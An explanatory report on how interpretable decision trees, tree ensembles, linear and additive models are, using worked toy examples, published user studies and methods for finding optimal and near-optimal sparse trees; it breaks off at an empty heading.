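# How interpretable are decision trees, ensembles and neural networks, and what do pictures of a network's inner layers leave out?

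## What does it mean to understand a model?

In machine learning, a model is a program that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. It learns the link between the two from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain such a system, or to present it, in terms a human can understand. They add that many systems do not need it. A postal sorting machine, for example, needs no explanation, because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. People want to see how a model reaches its answers when they cannot fully write down what they want from it. For instance, no list of tests covers every way a complex machine might fail, and a bank may want to lend fairly without having an exact formula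 for fairness.

How much we can see inside a model depends on what kind it is. This report focuses on decision trees, ensembles of trees, and neural networks. A toy problem is enough to show how they differ.

### One task, three kinds of model

A decision tree is a sequence of questions about an input, in which each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the final answer. A well-known teaching data set records whether somebody played tennis on each of a number of days, along with the day's humidity (normal or high), outlook (overcast, rain or sunny) and wind (strong or weak). Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, ran a tree-learning program on this data. The program chooses questions that sort the past days well, and it produced a very small tree that doesn't use wind. If the humidity is normal, the tree predicts "play". If the humidity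 is high, it predicts "play" when the outlook is overcast and "no play" when it is rainy or sunny.

An ensemble combines the predictions of many simpler models, here mostly trees. One example is the random forest, which Breiman (2001) preferred to its rivals in *Statistical Modeling*. To build one, a program draws a random resample of the past days and grows a tree on it, considering only a few randomly chosen features at each question. It does this 50 or 100 times, and each tree gets one vote. On a humid, rainy day with a weak wind, the tree above predicts "no play". Another tree might test the outlook first and then, on rainy days, the wind, and predict "play". A third, which uses humidity alone, predicts "no play". If these were the only three trees, the forest would predict "no play" by two votes to one. A person can still read each tree, but the forest's prediction depends on the votes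 of all of them.

Boosting also builds an ensemble, one tree at a time, with each new tree correcting the errors of the sum so far. A first small tree might give every humid day a score of −0.4. A second, grown on what the first got wrong, might add 0.7 when the sky is overcast, so that a humid, overcast day ends up at 0.3, and a positive total means "play". (The older version that Breiman describes gets there by changing the weight of the training examples from round to round.)

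A neural network works by arithmetic instead of questions. Each of its components, called units, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. A unit's output for a given input is its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Together, the activations of a layer between input and output form an intermediate representation. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors on past examples. In networks that process images, a unit is often a channel, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture, so its activation is a map of numbers.

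Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with invented weights. Let *h* be 1 on humid days, *o* be 1 on overcast days and *w* be 1 in strong wind, and let each be 0 otherwise. There are two units in the middle and one output:

*u*₁ = max(0, 2*h* − *o* + *w*)

*u*₂ = max(0, *o* + *w*)

score = *u*₁ − *u*₂

The network predicts "no play" whenever the score is above 1. Checking every combination shows that it agrees with the tennis tree on every possible day. The same activation of the first unit can go with opposite predictions. A humid, sunny day with weak wind gives *u*₁ = 2 and *u*₂ = 0, hence "no play", while a humid, overcast day with strong wind gives *u*₁ = 2 and *u*₂ = 2, hence "play". The wind has a weight in both units but never changes the outcome. All seven weights are visible, but these facts take much more effort to see than they do in the tree, and large networks have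 billions of weights.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers had for years been calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three things people might mean when they call a model transparent.

The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The tennis tree meets this standard, and so does the seven-weight network if the person works with pencil and paper. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. A model's size can therefore matter more than its type, and a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact network. To get a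 prediction from a tree, a person follows only one path from the top to a leaf, so the work may stay small even when the whole tree is far too large to take in. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the length of the computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by his scheme, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

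Decomposability, the second sense, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. The question "Is the humidity high?" has one, but the quantity *u*₁ has no obvious one. Parts that look meaningful can still mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system, so it is a mistake to read that weight as the effect of the vaccine.

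The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, even on data not yet collected. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, using new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Someone can also understand the training procedure without understanding the model it produces. For example, the procedure for building a random forest can be described in a paragraph, but the resulting model may contain a hundred trees.

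The alternative to reading the model itself is post-hoc explanation, where someone explains the model after training with, for example, a list of similar past cases, a sentence of justification, or a picture of what a unit responds to. Lipton notes that this works on opaque models without reducing their accuracy, but warns that the explanation may be plausible and wrong. People also explain their own decisions this way. Lipton's example is college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden racial or gender discrimination.

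Accounts also differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an account local if it gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application, and global if it gives the patterns that hold in general. For the tennis tree, "humid but overcast, therefore play" is a local account. The whole tree is the global account, and every local account can be read off it. A large network usually has no readable global account like this. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output, is only a local account. Lipton warns that the map may look very different after moving a single pixel.

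### Breiman's grades

The usual ranking, with trees as the readable models and forests as the accurate ones, owes much to Breiman's paper, which gave models letter grades. Izza and colleagues trace trees' reputation for being interpretable back at least that far. Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, was criticizing his own profession. He estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming an equation for how nature had produced the data, and he thought they rarely checked how well it predicted anything. He wanted models to be judged by their accuracy on new data.

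| | Prediction | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | B | A+ |
| Random forest | A+ | F |

The grades for prediction are based on measured error rates. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets, though the gap varied. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a set of letters, from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, and only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. The forest would also have come first on each of four data sets from an earlier contest among 18 methods. On handwritten ZIP-code digits, its error rate was 6.2%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network designed specifically for that data.

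There is much less evidence for the interpretability grades. Breiman supports the A+ for decision trees with a story from his study of delays in the Colorado criminal courts. He showed a large tree to the state's assembled judges. One of its splits singled out District N as slow, and on his way out Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known those people were dragging their feet. This is thin evidence, because the judge understood only one split, which agreed with what he already believed, and nobody asked the judges what the tree would predict for a new case. The F for random forests rests on Breiman's remark that disentangling the vote of 100 trees is a Herculean task, which seems fair. He gave neural networks no grade, remarking only that they are less interpretable than linear regression and usually more accurate.

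Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, disputes even the B that Breiman gave trees for prediction. She points out that he was grading CART, his own tree-growing program of 1984, and treated its performance as that of trees in general. Computers can now search for small trees that predict better than the ones CART finds. She argues that simple models do about as well as complicated ones on most tabular data with noisy outcomes, while neural networks dominate in vision and language.

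### Prediction as the test

Comparing things as different as a tree, a table of statistics from a forest and a picture of a network unit requires a test rather than impressions. Doshi-Velez and Kim list one that can handle all three, which they call forward simulation. A person gets an explanation and an input, and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true. This report therefore judges an account of a model by whether it lets a person predict what the model will do on inputs they have not seen. The test also works for parts of models, as when people try to guess from pictures which images will activate a unit.

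The test has to be set up carefully. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that many explanations reveal the model's output, which makes predicting it trivial. Participants can also do well by solving the problem themselves, since a decent model is mostly right, so Hase and Bansal balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. The test also needs a comparison without explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports the scores from Hase and Bansal's experiment: 70.7% for people without an explanation and 81.9% for people with LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around a single input. The margins of error are 6.9 and 8.8 points, so the two ranges overlap. The same paper replaced the participants with a trained program, which scored 94.2% with LIME after only 16 examples. The explanations apparently contained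 more information than people got from them.

Coverage matters as well as accuracy. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates an explanation by whether it leads people to correct predictions and whether it applies beyond the case at hand, and it allows for inputs on which a person cannot infer anything. "Overcast days are always 'play'" describes the tennis tree accurately but covers only four of the twelve possible days in that data set. The choice of new inputs matters too. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician D. R. Cox objected that people often want predictions under conditions quite different from those in the data. He was discussing models of nature, but the same concern applies when people predict what a model will do.

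People seem able to pass the test without understanding the rule. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch. Participants did 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 without. With fully correct heatmaps, the average score was 69% (guessing gives 50%), and 23 of the 51 people in that group scored at least 80%. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Perhaps the rule is hard to put into words, as Baer and colleagues allow, or perhaps some people had learned to use the heatmap without working out what the AI did. Asking people whether they understand is a worse guide. Among those whose heatmaps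 were only 55% correct, the average score was 52.5%, close to guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

A person can also predict a model's output perfectly without knowing why the model produces it or whether anyone should rely on it. Lipton retells the case of a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Anyone who knew this could predict how asthma would affect the next patient's score. The reason lay outside the model. Asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment, which had kept their death rate down. A hospital that used the model to decide who could be given less care would have taken away the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

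## How is a decision tree read, and when does reading it stop working?

The program that grows a tree starts with all the past cases in one group and looks for the question that best separates them. Suppose a clinic has records of ten patients, five ill and five well, which show who had a fever and who had a cough:

| | Fever and cough | Fever only | Cough only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
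| Well | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

To compare the two questions, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity. Pick a member of the group at random and give it a label drawn at random in the group's own proportions. The Gini impurity is the chance that the label is wrong. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the group that belongs to class *i*,

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

For the whole clinic, the impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.50, the highest value possible with two classes. The fever question divides the patients into a group with 4 ill and 1 well, and a group with 1 ill and 4 well. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so the average, weighted by group size, is also 0.32. The cough question produces a group of eight (5 ill, 3 well) and a group of two (both well), with a weighted average of 0.375. The fever question lowers the impurity more, so the program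 puts it first.

The program then repeats the procedure inside each group. Among the five patients with a fever, the cough question completely separates the ill from the well. Among the five without a fever, the question would only lower the impurity from 0.32 to 0.30 and wouldn't change any prediction, so the program stops there. The finished tree has three leaves. It predicts "well" for patients without a fever, "ill" for patients with a fever and a cough, and "well" for patients with a fever and no cough.

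A new patient with a fever and no cough follows the fever branch, then the no-cough branch, and reaches the prediction "well". The answers along the path explain the prediction, although a path can include more answers than are needed to determine it (here "no cough" would have been enough).

### Leaves, depth and the wording of the questions

A tree with three leaves is easy to read, but real trees often have many more. Breslow and Aha (1997), in *Simplifying decision trees*, observed that for many practical tasks, programs produced trees that were too large and complex for their users to understand. Lipton distinguishes between a model's size and the length of its computation. For a tree, these are the number of leaves and the depth, meaning the number of questions on the longest path.

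Limiting a tree's depth doesn't always reduce its accuracy. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees with at most 4 levels of questions to trees that could have up to 20. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their explanations contained well over the five to nine items that the paper takes as the limit of human understanding. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the deep trees because it left out pruning, the usual step of cutting back branches that add little.

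Another way to get a smaller tree is to allow more complicated questions. An ordinary tree compares a feature with a single threshold ("Is the temperature above 38°C?"), but *Literati* (2026) uses a more flexible function of the feature. On one data set, a tree of this kind with 25 leaves fitted the training data as well as an ordinary tree with 35, and on another, 20 leaves fitted as well as 40. It isn't clear that the smaller trees are easier to read, because each question takes longer to understand, and the number of leaves doesn't measure that.

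Understanding a tree also depends on knowing what its features mean. A doctor knows what a fever is and can tell whether a question about it makes sense. If the same tree used columns called V17 and V32, a person could still follow it but couldn't tell if a question made no sense.

### Experiments with readers

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability without an experiment, but others have since tested how well people read them. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared trees with lists of rules and with decision tables, which set out each combination of conditions next to its outcome. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers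 recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. According to the summary by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, the tables did best. So a tree may not be the most readable way to write down a set of decisions, at least for beginners.

Piltaver and colleagues studied what makes one decision tree harder to read than another. They used trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, choosing animals so that everyone would know the features. Of the 69 people who took part, 52 completed the survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computer specialists. They did four kinds of task with the tree on the screen.

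| Task | What people had to work out | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Which class the tree predicts for a given animal | 97.6% |
| Validate | Whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Explain | Which facts about an animal must change, and which must stay, for the tree to predict a different class | 87.7% |
| Discover | Which property is unusual for a class, such as being flightless for a bird | 72.8% |

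The classification task is forward simulation, and people nearly always got it right. How hard they found a question depended most on how far down the tree they had to go to answer it. In the classification task, deeper questions took longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and felt harder in 16 of 18, but depth had no effect on accuracy. The few mistakes looked like random slips. Having more leaves in the tree also slowed people down, but only when the answer wasn't near the top.

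People did worse when they had to consider more than one path. In the "explain" task, they had to find what would send the animal to a different leaf, and the experts were right 96% of the time compared with 83% for the students. The gap grew in the "discover" task, where the experts were right 89% of the time and the students 64%. So a person who can predict the output for any animal may still have trouble with questions about the tree as a whole. The conditions were also favorable, since everybody had some training in computing and no tree had more than 11 leaves. Piltaver and colleagues limited the size to keep the text in the trees legible, and they don't count this as a drawback, since people rarely use large trees in practice.

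Other experiments also suggest that more complexity slows people down before it makes them less accurate. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports six experiments, each with 100 recruits, on explanations of different sizes, though none were trees. Adding terms to the explanation's output or repeating variables had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. But the analysis only included people who could already do the task reasonably well, which may have hidden some of the difficulty.

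Whether people can see the tree also matters. In *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), 16 people sorted rows of a table into categories using patterns taken from a decision tree. They recognized the top-ranked rows well while they could see the patterns, but did much worse from memory. Fourteen of the 16 preferred a rival method, though it was the one the paper proposed. Someone who has to anticipate a model's behavior in daily work without a diagram is closer to the people working from memory.

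In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants used a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network to help them make decisions. They rated the tree and the list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and they finished their five prompts faster with the tree or the list.

Laypeople are less enthusiastic than these ratings might suggest. Some participants interviewed for *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to end users, called the tree the most logical format. But several thought that even a tree with two features and two layers didn't belong on the first screen, and one said it would be hard to explain to family. Another, looking at predicted house prices, only wanted to see where their own house was on the tree: "Then I can chase the features of my house." Highlighting one path would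 help this person with one prediction, but it would hide the rest of the tree, which they would need to predict the price of a different house.

Designers can also use such experiments to choose between trees. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes an experiment in which researchers used decision trees to train people to spot patients who needed further tests for cancer. How well people understood a tree varied with its characteristics. The researchers then built a model to predict how well people would understand a tree, and used it to select trees for a second task, on Crohn's disease. People understood the selected trees better and classified patients more accurately.

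### A tree made of pixels

All these experiments used questions about things people have names for. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a tree on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The only features are the brightness values of individual pixels, so each question has the form "Is this pixel brighter than this value?", which anyone can answer by looking up a number.

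The tree has 5,957 nodes. Since every question has two branches, 2,978 of these are questions and 2,979 are leaves, or about 300 leaves for each of the ten digits. At least one path must be 12 or more questions long. Despite its size, the tree identifies only 87.55% of new digits correctly, while three neural networks in the same experiment scored between 98.33% and 99.49%. Bai and colleagues say the gap arises because a tree can't learn the spatial relationships among raw pixels. Training trees on a network's output probabilities, which contain more information than the bare labels, raised the best score only to 88.57%, and that tree still had 5,173 nodes.

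With enough patience, a person can predict this tree's output perfectly by following the path for each picture, but tracing one picture doesn't help them predict the next. If a 7 they have already traced is moved two pixels to the right, different pixels are dark, and they have to start again at the top to find out what the tree will predict. In the tennis tree, "overcast, therefore play" covers many days at once, but the digit tree has no comparable summary of what it takes for a picture to be a 7.

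Bai and colleagues acknowledge that listing a path doesn't explain much when the input is a picture. They suggest marking the pixels on the path in red instead, and show the result for three examples of each digit. The red pixels roughly follow the digit's outline, which they take as a sign of strong interpretability. That seems too generous, because the marks show which pixels the tree used, but not which brightness values it compared or what would have changed its answer. They also don't test whether people who see the marks can predict the tree's output for other pictures.

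### Searching for the best small tree

A better procedure might find smaller trees. The usual one is greedy, meaning that it picks the question that looks best at each step and never goes back, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. For example, a disease might affect people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, in a group of patients where all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either variant alone leaves each branch half ill and half well, so the impurity stays at 0.50 and the greedy procedure has no basis for choosing either question, even though asking about both would separate the patients perfectly.

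The alternative is to define what counts as a good tree and search for the best one. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, use the standard objective, which adds a penalty for each leaf to the error rate. For a tree *T*, with *N*(*T*) leaves, and past data *D*,

*C*(*T*, *D*) = (share of cases in *D* that *T* gets wrong) + λ · *N*(*T*)

The best tree is the one with the lowest *C* among all trees up to a chosen depth. Each leaf adds λ to *C*, so with λ = 0.02, an extra leaf lowers *C* only if it corrects more than 2% of the cases. The tree for the ten patients gets one case wrong and has three leaves, so its *C* is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. Asking about fever alone would give two errors and two leaves, raising *C* to 0.24.

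This penalty only roughly approximates readability. It counts leaves, but the depth of the path mattered more in Piltaver and colleagues' experiment. The depth limit partly makes up for this.

There are too many possible trees to try them all. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4 for only 20 yes-or-no features. Finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But a program can avoid most of the work. After a question has divided the patients into two groups, the best subtree for one group doesn't depend on the other, so the program can find each subtree separately and combine the results. Different sequences of questions often lead to the same group (fever then cough, or cough then fever), so the program can store the solution and reuse it.

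The program can also rule out whole families of trees by calculating a lower bound on their total penalty. With 1,000 patients and λ = 0.02, each leaf adds as much to the penalty as 20 errors. Suppose a group would have 15 errors if the program turned it into a leaf, for a total penalty of 35. Splitting the group would require at least two leaves, which add 40 before counting any errors, so no question can improve on the leaf. Or suppose the program has already found a tree with a total penalty of 120 and is now considering trees that split first by age. If the best subtree for the younger patients has a penalty of 110, and the older patients need at least one leaf, which adds 20, then every tree of this kind has a penalty of at least 130, and the program can discard them all without building any.

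According to Arslan and colleagues, programs that combine these ideas can typically find the best tree of limited size for a real data set in seconds, and such trees balance size and accuracy better than trees built greedily. Larger problems can take much longer. On a data set of about 40,000 news articles with 196 yes-or-no features, Heile and colleagues report that one exact program, STreeD, took more than twenty hours, while another, GOSDT, ran out of memory.

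A tree is "optimal" here if no other tree of the permitted depth, using the given features, has a lower loss on the past data. An optimal tree can still be wrong about the world, and other trees may have the same loss.

### One changed record

The ten patients show both that greedy trees are unstable and that optimal trees have limits. Suppose the clinic finds that it wrongly recorded a cough for one of the well patients without a fever. The fever question still gives an impurity of 0.32. But the cough question now divides the patients into a group of seven (5 ill, 2 well) and a group of three (all well), so its impurity drops from 0.375 to 0.286. The program now asks about cough first, and asks about fever only among the patients who cough.

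Correcting one record has changed the tree's first question. A doctor who read the old tree might have concluded that fever is the main sign of this illness, while one who reads the new tree might conclude that cough is, even though the two trees make the same prediction for every possible patient. In larger trees, the predictions often change too, because the first question determines which cases each later question has to separate, so a different first question can change everything below it.

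Searching for the best tree doesn't solve this. Even on the uncorrected records, a tree that tests for cough first and then fever has one error and three leaves, giving it a score of 0.16, the same as the tree that tests for fever first. Both are optimal, so a program that returns a single tree has to pick one for reasons unrelated to illness.

### All the trees that are nearly as good

Instead of picking one tree, one can ask for all the good ones. The near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set, contains every tree whose cost is within a chosen margin ε of the best tree *T*\*:

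*C*(*T*, *D*) ≤ (1 + ε) · *C*(*T*\*, *D*)

If the best tree has a loss of 0.200 and ε is 3%, the set includes every tree with a loss of up to 0.206. A tree with the same number of leaves as the best one could therefore misclassify an additional 0.6% of the cases. For the ten patients, the set contains only the two trees that tie for first place, but real data sets can have vastly more. Arslan and colleagues note that with ten features and a depth of four, there may be over 10¹² near-optimal trees. These are still a tiny share of all possible trees. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate of around 10⁻³⁷ percent, even for a set that allows five percentage points more error than the best model, so sampling trees at random would almost never find one.

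TreeFARMS, which Xin and colleagues introduced in 2022, was the first program dedicated to listing the complete set for trees with a leaf penalty. It first finds the best tree and uses that tree's penalized error to set the threshold. Then it works down from the full data, considering each possible question in turn. If the best subtrees on the two sides of a question have a combined penalized error above the threshold, the program drops the question, because no tree starting with it can belong to the set. Otherwise, it explores both sides, allowing each a penalized error up to the threshold minus the other side's lowest. An ordinary search for the best tree discards anything that can't beat the best one so far, whereas TreeFARMS discards only what exceeds the threshold. It stores the remaining pieces in a shared graph from which it can assemble every tree in the set.

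The drawback is that the user has to choose the margin in advance. If it is too small, there may be hardly any trees, and if it is too large, there may be billions. Arslan and colleagues' program, SORTD, instead produces the trees in order from best to worst, so the user can stop at any point and already have the best ones. It keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question and gives each subtree a score, where lower is better. In their example, the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and those on the right score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20, the next 0.42 and the third 0.50, and the program calculates each only when the user asks for it. In their tests on 30 data sets, SORTD was up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS and usually needed less than a gigabyte of memory.

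The PRAXIS program by Heile and colleagues gives up the guarantee of finding every tree. Before exploring a question, it quickly estimates how good the subtrees on each side could be, using a mostly greedy method, and drops the question if the estimates add up to more than the threshold. Because these estimates can be too pessimistic, the program sometimes misses a tree that belongs in the set. On 22 data sets for which the complete set was available, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. It needed 35 seconds for a data set on customer churn with 472 features, while SORTD took over 34 hours. On a physics data set with 11 million cases, PRAXIS finished in 40 minutes and none of the other programs finished within the limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes, so nobody can check how many trees PRAXIS misses on problems of that size.

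These tests also qualify the earlier comparison between SORTD and TreeFARMS. TreeFARMS finished on only four of the 24 data sets in Heile and colleagues' main table, which supports the claim that SORTD handles large problems better. But TreeFARMS was faster on three of those four, and on a set of taxi records it took 12.5 seconds compared with SORTD's 365.

People can search a list of good trees for one that suits them. A hospital could look for a tree that doesn't use age, for instance, and a bank could look for one that treats two groups of applicants more equally. Arslan and colleagues also used the list to examine how much a single tree reveals about which features matter. They measured each feature's importance by removing it and seeing how much worse the best trees scored, which is one of several ways to measure importance across many models. They then compared the rankings from the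 best tree alone with those from the top 10,000 trees, for 29 data sets.

The best tree was fairly good at identifying the five most important features. The overlap score, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, was at least 0.8 for 19 of the data sets. That is a strict standard, since two lists of five that differ in one feature score only 0.67. With the top 100 trees instead of the best one, 26 data sets met it.

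The order of the features was much less reliable. Arslan and colleagues compared the full rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of features and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. A value of 0.7 means they agree on 85% of the pairs. The ranking from the best tree reached 0.7 for only 5 of the 29 data sets, and the ranking from the top 100 trees did so for 17.

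So reading a tree shows how that tree makes its predictions, but doesn't by itself show whether a different tree would fit the data equally well. Someone who has studied a tree can predict its output for a new patient, but may have to start over if the clinic adds a month of records and retrains it. They also can't tell whether every good tree needs the feature at the top or whether it was chosen over another by a small margin. The judge in Colorado who saw District N singled out in Breiman's tree took it as confirmation that the district was slow. Perhaps it was, but other trees might have predicted the delays just as well without using District N, and nobody could have found that out by reading Breiman's tree.

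## Which other classical models can be read directly, and what does that cost in accuracy?

A decision tree cuts measurements into ranges, so two patients with temperatures of 37.9°C and 38.1°C can end up in different leaves. Linear regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, has no such jumps:

prediction = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each weight in a linear model is how much the prediction changes when that input rises by one and the others stay the same. If a model of house prices has a weight of $2,000 per square meter, ten extra square meters add $20,000 to the predicted price of any house. Someone who knows the prediction for one house can therefore work out the prediction for a similar one just from the differences between them, which isn't possible with a tree.

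Logistic regression adapts this to yes-or-no outcomes by turning the sum, or score, into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Adding 0.7 to the score roughly doubles the odds. That raises a 1% risk to about 2%, but a 50% risk only to 67%. A reader who takes "doubles the odds" to mean "doubles the risk" will greatly overestimate the increase for the patient who started at 50%.

The weights become unreliable when inputs are closely correlated. Suppose a program predicts people's height from the lengths of their left and right legs. Since almost everyone's legs are about equally long, "2 × left" fits the data about as well as "5 × left − 3 × right", and a few new records could switch the program from one formula to the other. A reader of the second formula might conclude that a long right leg makes people shorter. The formulas also give different predictions for people whose legs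 differ in length. For a left leg of 81 cm and a right leg of 80 cm, they predict heights of 162 cm and 165 cm. As with the two trees that tied on the clinic's records, a person can compute each model's output exactly and still learn little about how leg length relates to height.

A linear model can also be hard to read because of its size. One of the 51 data sets in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes each molecule with more than 1,700 numbers, and a linear model for it can have as many weights. A program can force most of them to zero, but when several inputs carry the same information, it's partly luck which one keeps a nonzero weight. Analysts also often construct inputs that are hard to interpret, such as the logarithm of a ratio of two lab values, and knowing the weight on such an input doesn't help much.

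A plain linear model assigns a drug the same effect for every patient. If the drug helps only younger patients, an analyst has to add a term for the combination of drug and age, and then the weight on the drug alone no longer describes its effect.

### Scores and rule lists

A scoring system is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in people with a type of irregular heartbeat. A patient gets 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and 2 points for an earlier stroke. Anyone can memorize these rules and work out a patient's score in their head.

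Such a simple score leaves out detail. A patient gains a point on their 75th birthday, and diabetes adds the same number of points whatever other conditions the patient has. Rounding an ordinary model's weights to whole numbers can also distort the scores. If five symptoms have weights of 0.4 and a sixth has 1.6, the five round to 0 and the sixth rounds to 2. A patient with the first five symptoms then scores 0 and a patient with only the sixth scores 2, even though the first patient's original total was higher (2.0 against 1.6). Some programs avoid this by searching directly for the best whole-number weights, much as others search for the best small tree.

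A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the prediction. Here is an example from Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, with letters for yes-or-no facts about a case:

1. If A and C, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if B, D and F, predict no.
3. Otherwise, if C but not A, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, if D and F, predict no.
5. Otherwise, if neither A nor C, predict yes.
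6. Otherwise, if F, predict no.
7. Otherwise, predict yes.

In a case where A and F are true and C and D are false, rule 6 gives "no". F alone isn't enough for that answer, though a reader might report it as the reason. If A were also false, rule 5 would give "yes", and if C were true, rule 1 would give "yes". Each "otherwise" means that none of the rules above it applied, so rules near the bottom are much harder to understand than they look.

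One remedy is a falling rule list, in which each rule has a lower risk than the one before, so the patients in most danger need the fewest questions. But a list allows only one chain of questions. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) allows some branching. In a falling tree, whenever one answer leads to a leaf and the other leads to more questions, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf those questions can lead to. A nurse who has passed a leaf with a 60% risk therefore knows that the path can't end at a leaf with a higher one.

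To find such trees, the program minimizes

(share of cases the tree gets wrong) + μ · *H*(*T*)

where *H*(*T*) is the number of questions for which both answers lead to further questions. A rule list has none. With μ = 0.01, a branch has to correct 1% of the cases to pay for itself, and with μ = 1, only lists remain. Babbar and colleagues compared the two settings on 21 data sets. The trees had a lower error on 18, but the lists needed fewer questions, on average, to reach a prediction for high-risk cases on 20 (strictly, for cases where the outcome did occur).

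They also predicted deaths in intensive care, using equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived. The best list classified 66% of new patients correctly, and the best falling tree 71%. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, reached 73% on the same yes-or-no inputs and 78% on the original measurements. So five of the seven points between the falling tree and XGBoost's best result seem to come from turning measurements into yes-or-no inputs, and the other two from using a small tree.

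Because the data were balanced, the leaves overstate patients' risk of death. Only about 10% of the patients in the original data died, so a leaf that shows a risk of 80% in the balanced data corresponds to a risk of about 32% among all patients.

### Adding up curves

A generalized additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

score = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

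The curve for age might be flat until 60 and then climb steeply, which a single weight can't express. To predict the model's output for a given case, a person looks up the height of each curve and adds them up.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns these curves with boosted trees. It grows a very small tree using only the first input, then one using only the second to correct the remaining errors, and so on through all the inputs, for thousands of rounds. It then adds up the trees for each input. Their sum depends on that input alone, so a single graph can replace them. Ordinary boosted trees can't be graphed this way because each tree can use several inputs at once.

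Curves for single inputs miss effects that exist only when inputs are combined. For the disease that affects people with exactly one of two gene variants, both curves would be flat. An EBM can therefore include a limited number of terms of the form *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂), shown as heat maps, but it still misses patterns that require three inputs. Working out a prediction from 30 curves and ten heat maps takes 40 lookups. The problem with the two legs also remains, because when inputs move together, an effect can be divided between their curves in many ways.

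### Asthma and pneumonia

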